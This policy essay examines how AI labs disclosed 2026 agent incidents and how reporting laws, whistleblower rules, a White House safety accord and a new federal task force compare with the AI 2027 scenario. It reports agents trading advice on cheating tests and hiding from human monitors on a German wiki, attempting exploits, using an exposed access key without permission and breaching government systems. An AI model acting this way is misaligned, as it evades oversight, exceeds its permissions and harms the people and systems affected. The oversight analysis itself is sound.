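The German wiki incident comes closest to the plot of *AI 2027*. From 11 May to 2 July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a site for programmers, as a message board. The four researchers who investigated attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, according to EFE's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI*. The agents exchanged advice on cheating in tests and hiding their behaviour from human monitors. When the site's moderators started deleting pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others.

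*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI looked at the site, which suggests that staff had found out and intervened. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters had reported it. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured staff, but did not say when it had learned of the agents' activity.

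After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI to ask whether there had been similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. If employees did know by early July, OpenAI had the relevant information at the time and chose not to share it. Legislators then read about it in the press, much as they do in the story.

The European Commission may have known more, but reports conflict. According to CNA's *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent an incident report about the wiki, but did not say when. Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* listed the wiki among the incidents OpenAI had not reported. Perhaps OpenAI reported it only after the story was out, which would make both accounts roughly true.

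Outside researchers also revealed the RubyGems incident, in which OpenAI's agents used a public software registry and, the researchers believe, tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI has described the activity as harmless and could not confirm the attempted exploit. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that another research group, Transluce, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Education Department's website by agents that seemed to belong to OpenAI. None of the seven channels by which a government can learn about a private technology quite fits these researchers, who had no inside access and followed traces that agents had left on public websites.

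On 16 September OpenAI published six more cases of misbehaviour together with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, the company had discovered one case on 9 August, 38 days before publication, another on 9 July, 69 days before, and others on 25 May, 114 days before. In one of the May cases, a model had used somebody's exposed access key without permission while answering a routine question. Most of these cases did little harm outside the company, but they show that a lab can take months to disclose incidents it already knows about.

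Under the framework, OpenAI aims to disclose incidents faster, publishing simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. There is no timetable for complex cases, including those in which the company may have to notify a third party. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of these. The deadlines also apply only to publication, so they would not have required OpenAI to notify the Australian government.

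An early report can still be wrong. In July Anthropic described its three breaches as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. After more analysis it withdrew that judgment, and it now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It also regrets relying so heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The Commission had heard about the breaches within days, but the first public explanation was too favourable to the models.

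Outsiders need the company's permission to check such explanations. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the Hugging Face attack, but limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and their time in its offices to a few days. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR need to stay on good terms with the labs to keep their access. Anthropic has since given METR broader terms for investigating Anthropic's own incidents, with eight weeks to investigate and the option of more.

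### The October hearing

Australia's parliament questioned both companies in Sydney on 6 October, 13 days after Albanese's announcement. Sam Altman declined to attend, so OpenAI sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who began with an apology. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon said OpenAI sent its email 29 days after recording the breach because it had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to anyone affected. He said the company had since learned "that it is better to inform even with partial information".

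This sounds like an ordinary corporate instinct, and it could cause a delay without anybody plotting to deceive a government. But it lets the company control when officials can start their own inquiry. Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, so nothing else was likely to force OpenAI to hurry.

OpenAI had said the week before that it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using around 7,000 specialised chips to go through about 50 petabytes of records. It has notified over 100 organisations around the world. Its review of agents' tests goes back to November 2025, so earlier incidents may stay undiscovered. Anthropic might have missed the 19 visa forms of August 2025 if it had chosen the same starting point.

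Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the hearing that his company had found no unauthorised activity on Australian government systems, and that if it ever did, it would tell the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Anthropic had by then known about the false tip in Philadelphia for eight days. It told the police there the next day, according to the dates in Hindustan Times. It contacted the State Department about the visa forms the day after that, according to *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) in PJ Media, a partisan outlet that cites a department official for the number of forms. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reported that Anthropic also briefed the White House on the cases that involved American agencies.

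Both labs said they would welcome a legal duty to report, and the Australian government is considering one. The US federal task force that had demanded notification in October was still working on national reporting standards in November, according to CNA.

### What the law requires

The table applies four sets of rules to the Medicare breach. Its last column gives the date by which OpenAI would have had to report, counting from 12 August and assuming that the breach qualified.

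| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Models used only inside the lab | Medicare deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Quarterly, under a proposed rule | US Commerce Department | Covered from training onwards | After September |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office | Covered in part | 27 August |
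| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | 72 hours in most cases | An office in the state's financial regulator | Covered in part | 15 August |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a code of practice | EU AI Office | Disputed | 17 or 27 August |

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, would have given the US government the best information about models that labs had not yet released. It directed the Commerce Department to collect information from any company training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, covering the training, the protection of the model's weights and the results of safety tests. In 2024 the department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final.

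The order did not cover incidents, so it would have done little to help Services Australia. OpenAI could not have mentioned the breach in a report due in July because the company had not yet found it, and the next report would have come after the September email. Officials might still have learned that OpenAI had an unreleased model that was good at breaking into computers, and they could then have asked how the company was containing it.

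SB 53 covers only severe incidents. These include deaths and injuries from a stolen model or loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Its clause on deceptive evasion applies only if a model deceives its own developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The Medicare agent hurt nobody, and it got around the Australian government's barriers rather than its developer's. The wiki case fits the clause better because the agents shared ways of hiding from human monitors, but someone would still have to show that this raised the risk of a catastrophe.

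The RAISE Act closely follows California's definition, so it would probably have excluded the breach too, even if it had been in force. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the American transparency laws passed so far would not cover incidents like these.

Europe has had more success. On 23 July, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had notified the Commission about the Hugging Face attack, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. A week later, a Commission official said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies already had a legal duty to report, and the Commission was about to gain the power to enforce it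 on 2 August, which may have helped.

The duty may not apply to these incidents, though. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, and the code of practice that accompanies the act sets limits of five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for many other cases. But the act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts therefore doubt whether the act covers these incidents, while a Commission official argues that it can if a model breaks out of a test and affects the European market.

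The Commission has since asked both labs for detailed information. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, describes this as an investigation and says lawyers dispute its legal basis. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes a middle position, arguing that the Hugging Face attack was reportable but future incidents may not be. The case that the Medicare incident was reportable is weak, because it involved an unreleased model entering a computer system in Australia.

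None of the four rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. The reports would have gone to Washington, Sacramento, Albany or Brussels, and Services Australia would have heard only if someone there passed the news on. Even if they had done so immediately, California's deadline would have cut the 83-day delay by 14 days and New York's by 26. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days. A duty to monitor agents during tests, and to keep and search the records, would do more than a shorter deadline.

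### What researchers found missing

Researchers who study internal deployment had predicted much of this. Besides the lack of outside signals, Kwon and Casper identified two weaknesses in the American and European rules of 2025. Their scope is unclear, so a company can reasonably conclude that they do not cover a model it has not released. The rules also rely on assessments at particular moments, although internal models keep changing.

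Most of the agents in these incidents were taking tests or going through training, not doing work for the company, and a lawyer could argue that this isn't "internal deployment" or use at all. California's quarterly summaries, for example, cover catastrophic risks from a developer's "internal use" of its models. If that phrase leaves out testing, a lab might report on the assistant that writes its software but not on an agent it has just trained to break into computers.

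When OpenAI published its framework, it noted that the industry has no common standard for disclosing incidents or for internal deployments. The company hopes other labs will adopt similar standards and says it is working on ways to report safety incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese lab Moonshot AI have also disclosed incidents months late.

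### Protection for whistleblowers

When a company knows about an incident and says nothing, its employees may be the only people who can tell the government. California's SB 53 forbids frontier labs from punishing employees for doing so if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act, provided they have good reason to think that the lab has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The largest labs must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

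In the EU, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a confidential reporting channel. European law can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities have failed to respond or the public is in imminent danger. But the labs' most important teams work mainly in California.

The employees who spoke to Reuters about the wiki would have had trouble relying on SB 53, California's law, for protection. They went to a news agency, some of them may not have had safety jobs, and it would be hard to argue that a hijacked message board threatened 50 lives. The insider in *AI 2027* has a memo with much stronger evidence of danger but gives it to the *New York Times*. Under SB 53, the insider would have been safer sending it to the attorney general, who could have warned the White House without telling the public.

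## The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House responded to the AI agent incidents with a voluntary safety accord and a new task force. President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Five days later he announced the task force, a group of officials called the Super Intelligence Force. Together these are the nearest real counterpart to the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*, but the officials and company directors sit on separate bodies.

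### Four promises

Six executives signed the accord at the end of a White House lunch: Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft and Amazon are two of the biggest suppliers of computing power to AI labs.

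The accord is one page long. Its wording appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Each company agreed to set up:

- internal controls that monitor the abilities and alignment of its models "during training and deployment", and that keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed
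- assessments by an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board of directors, which oversees the controls and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor

The promise to monitor models during training is the most useful, because many of the year's incidents happened in training runs or tests, which the review under the June executive order doesn't cover.

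The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the government doesn't appoint the auditors or prescribe a testing method. The companies will meet regularly to write the standards themselves. They accept that it "may make sense" to turn the four steps into law later, and say they will follow the steps either way.

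### Who belongs to the Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. He leads it with Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Trump's former AI czar, David Sacks, are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026).

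None of the reported members runs a frontier lab, but several come from the technology business. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* notes that Michael was an executive at Uber and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks, who reportedly helped to delay the June order, is also a venture capitalist. The labs can expect such people to listen sympathetically even though the labs have no seat.

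The Force reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, his chief of staff. Trump gave it the job of coordinating federal policy and handling the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. When he announced it, nothing on record gave it a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*

At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the Force adopted a charter and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The White House said members didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to Bloomberg, as cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the accord.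 Michael is building a system for labs to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

The Force has 120 days to set out the risks and opportunities of AI and the federal government's responsibilities. Reports differ on when the 120 days began. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if they are counted from the announcement. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, counts from the adoption of the charter, which makes the deadline 12 February.

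### From a warning to an offer

On 9 October, six days before it had a charter, the Force made its first demand, telling AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour by their models. It called this a national security duty, not a voluntary step, and its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". In *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, Gold (2026) described the demand as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

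It is unclear what this power consisted of. The Force did not specify a penalty or a way to check compliance, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays other outlets' reports.

By 12 November the Force was offering incentives. Officials at a closed White House meeting urged government agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension. Accounts differ on whom this would help. Bloomberg, as relayed by Shorouk News in *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, reported that the relief was meant to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller reported in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* that it was for organisations whose defences had failed against AI-driven attacks. CNA likewise reported that the Force wanted critical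 infrastructure providers to come forward without fear of legal consequences.

The difference matters because OpenAI was responsible for the agents in the Hugging Face attack, and Hugging Face was the victim. Two of the three accounts suggest that the Force meant to protect victims. If so, a lab would remain liable for what its agents do. Protecting victims could also help the government more than another warning to the labs. Hugging Face's decision to go public prompted most of the searches through the labs' records, and a bank that fears a lawsuit might stay silent.

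On 3 December, members of the Force met representatives of all six signatories, with SpaceX representing the former xAI. They agreed on dates for carrying out the accord, according to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company has formed its internal team and hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Each company has announced how it will put its internal controls in place |
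| 31 January 2027 | Minimum standards for internal controls are in force |
| 31 January 2027 | An independent committee of each board has met to review compliance |
| 1 or 12 February 2027 | The Force completes its report |

None of these had happened yet when the meeting ended. The companies promised to hire auditors but only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the end of January. The White House statement, as reported, included no penalty for missing a date.

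The two sides also repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. The statement followed a meeting between officials and the companies that had made the discoveries, so anyone who doubted it would have wanted to know who had checked the claim.

### Compared with the Oversight Committee

| | Oversight Committee in *AI 2027* | Super Intelligence Force | Board committees under the accord |
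|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Officials and company leaders | Officials, and Sacks | Directors of a single company |
| Power over internal use of a model | Can stop it | None announced | Can insist that management fix problems |
| Voting | 6–4 on Agent-4 | No reported vote on a model | Each board follows its own rules |
| Independent evidence | Very little before the vote on Agent-4 | Science advisers, federal testers and, later, incident reports | An auditor whom the company hires |
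| Public record | The White House announces the committee but its debates stay private | Short statements after closed meetings | No promise to publish audit reports |

The main difference is that no real body combines the government's authority with control of a model. If an auditor discovered that a lab was using a misaligned model in its research, the auditor would tell the lab's directors, who could make management stop using it. The accord doesn't require the directors to tell Clayton, and his Force has no announced power to order the lab to stop. The most likely failure under this arrangement is that a lab decides alone, which differs from the danger in *AI 2027*.

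Accounts of the Force's meetings from October to December record no vote by officials and executives on any model. This is only moderate evidence that there was none, since the main accounts come from the White House or from anonymous officials. But the executives attended on 3 December as guests, like the industrialists who met the Interim Committee in 1945, and their known role was to discuss commitments they had already made.

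On the day of the signing, Trump said he was thinking about a 10-member committee to oversee AI safety. That would be closer to the story, in which OpenBrain's committee also has 10 votes. He didn't name any members or explain how the committee would work. The idea may have developed into the Force.

A self-regulatory organisation could also give company leaders more authority. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reported that Clayton might let the industry set one up for safety and security standards. Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, has pointed to finance, where regulators developed risk models with firms. American stockbrokers already answer to a private body that writes and enforces rules under the commission's supervision. A similar body for AI would let labs make rules for one another, subject to official approval,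 but executives and officials would not vote together on whether to shut off a particular model.

### What American law would allow

In *AI 2027* the White House creates the Oversight Committee by amending OpenBrain's defence contract. That would be legal if OpenBrain agreed, since a supplier can give a customer almost any say over its work, but the agreement would be hard to get. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic change an existing $200 million contract to allow unrestricted military use of its model Claude, and Anthropic refused.

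The Pentagon could not simply rewrite the contract, so it threatened either to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to make the company adapt Claude to the military's needs, according to Common Dreams' *Hegseth Demands Anthropic Let Military Use AI However It Wants* (2026). It chose the supply chain designation, which a judge blocked in March. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, had objected that the label is meant for products that create security risks. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, called the formal notice illegal but conceded that it was much narrower than the first announcement. The Pentagon signed a deal with OpenAI on the night it announced the designation. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the White House has no equally good lab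 to turn to, which strengthens OpenBrain's position.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 would give a president more power, though Congress must periodically renew most of it. The act lets the government put its own orders ahead of those from a company's other customers, allocate scarce goods and services, and demand information. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used it to make some developers report safety test results, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). Industry groups objected that government review would slow innovation.

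Lawyers can reasonably disagree about whether the act lets the government change a model or its terms of use. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may refuse a priority order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale or if it doesn't supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms, and that an unrestricted Claude was a product it had never sold. The government could have replied that the software was the same and that suppliers don't get to decide how the military uses what it buys. The dispute over Anthropic didn't settle this question because the Pentagon chose the other threat.

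The transfer of rival labs' computing power in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* relies on an even broader reading of the Defense Production Act. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress, and the Act's powers to requisition property lapsed in 1953. A president could try to use the Act's remaining power to allocate goods and services, but the rival labs would have a strong case in court.

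A less dramatic part of the act fits a joint committee better. This part lets competing companies make voluntary agreements with the government for national defence and gives them some protection from antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Labs could use it to meet under official supervision and agree to limit internal use of their models, though nobody could force them to join.

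The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 would affect how public such a body had to be. Committees that advise the president or an agency must normally file a charter, have a balanced membership, announce their meetings and open them to the public. A committee made up entirely of regular federal employees is exempt. In a 2005 case about an energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney, a federal appeals court held that outsiders count as members only if they have a vote or a veto. Under that test, inviting the six companies on 3 December would not have made them members of the Force. Sacks is a harder case because his exact status and voting rights could matter. El Cronista reports that he left his post as AI czar when his term as a special government employee ran out.

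If Trump gave executives a vote on an advisory committee, the act's openness rules would probably apply. But those rules cover committees that give advice, so one that makes binding decisions, like the committee in *AI 2027*, might escape them. The rules also have exceptions for classified discussions, and the director of national intelligence can exempt committees that the director's office sets up or uses if national security requires it. A joint committee could therefore have great power and be required to disclose very little about its decisions.

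The committee's opponents would have a constitutional argument. People who exercise significant federal authority generally have to be properly appointed officers, and courts are wary of letting private parties use government power without official supervision. Defenders could answer that the committee's authority comes from a contract, so the executives are only exercising their company's rights. There is no close precedent, and a court might take longer to decide the question than the crisis lasts in *AI 2027*.

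### Congress, the FTC and the states

Congress created a small AI committee before Trump did. The defence act for 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April. Its members include the deputy secretary of defense and the second-ranking officers of the armed services, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. None of these members is a company leader.

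In the autumn, Congress had not yet renewed a 2015 law protecting companies that monitor their networks for attacks and share what they find. CNA reported in November that the law would expire in December, so the Force was asking companies to share more information just as they were about to lose an important legal protection for doing so. Trump had ruled out federal AI regulation, although some industry leaders had asked for it.

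Within days of the accord's signing, the FTC was preparing for legal action against AI companies over product safety, according to Shorouk News. Its chairman, Ferguson, also helps to lead the Force, so the same official may coordinate policy with a lab and sue it. This could make labs more willing to agree to the Force's requests but reluctant to share bad news with him.

The FTC could also give the accord some of the legal force it lacks. The commission can take action against companies that deceive their customers, and it has often done so when firms broke their published privacy promises. A lab that publicly promised to hire an outside auditor and never did might be open to the same charge. A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is much easier to test than a promise of "robust" controls, which is probably too vague to sue over.

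California has binding rules in SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws cover only severe incidents, so in some respects the companies promised more in the accord than either state requires. But the states can fine companies that break their laws. Companies also report to state officials, which makes it harder for one committee in Washington to control all the information.

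### The federal testing centre

A government that wants evidence from outside the labs needs people who can test models. The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned a few months later. By August Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on models.

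Officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two unnamed former government officials quoted in AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Critics worry the White House could soften or suppress findings that the industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

The informal line to the White House does not necessarily mean that anyone has interfered with a test, and neither former official is reported to have alleged it. The line could even reduce the problem of late information, since a warning would reach the president's staff sooner. The end of public reports is more serious because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's findings with what the White House tells them, and so would find it hard to notice interference.

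### Self-regulation or the start of oversight?

Those who see the accord as self-regulation can cite almost every part of it. The companies write the standards, send the reports to their own directors and choose the auditors, who have a reason to soften their criticism if they want to be hired again. Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and AP found that his administration had not explained how it would monitor the results. AP also notes that labs can limit what outside evaluators see, or stop using them.

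The main argument that the accord provides real oversight is how quickly it became more specific. A page of general promises acquired deadlines in 65 days, and the country's intelligence chief now leads a working group on it. The labs also know from June's export control order against Anthropic what the administration can do to a company that displeases it, so complying with its requests is only partly voluntary. The rules for gene splicing also began with a voluntary halt and became conditions for federal funding within two years.

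For now, the accord is better described as self-regulation, because no official is entitled to read an auditor's report. With access to the reports, officials would learn about a dangerous internal model without waiting for a briefing or a leak. The White House could require that access without creating a joint committee, and it would inform the government more than giving a chief executive a vote would. If a company fails to hire an auditor by 31 December, the response will show whether the deadlines are enforced.
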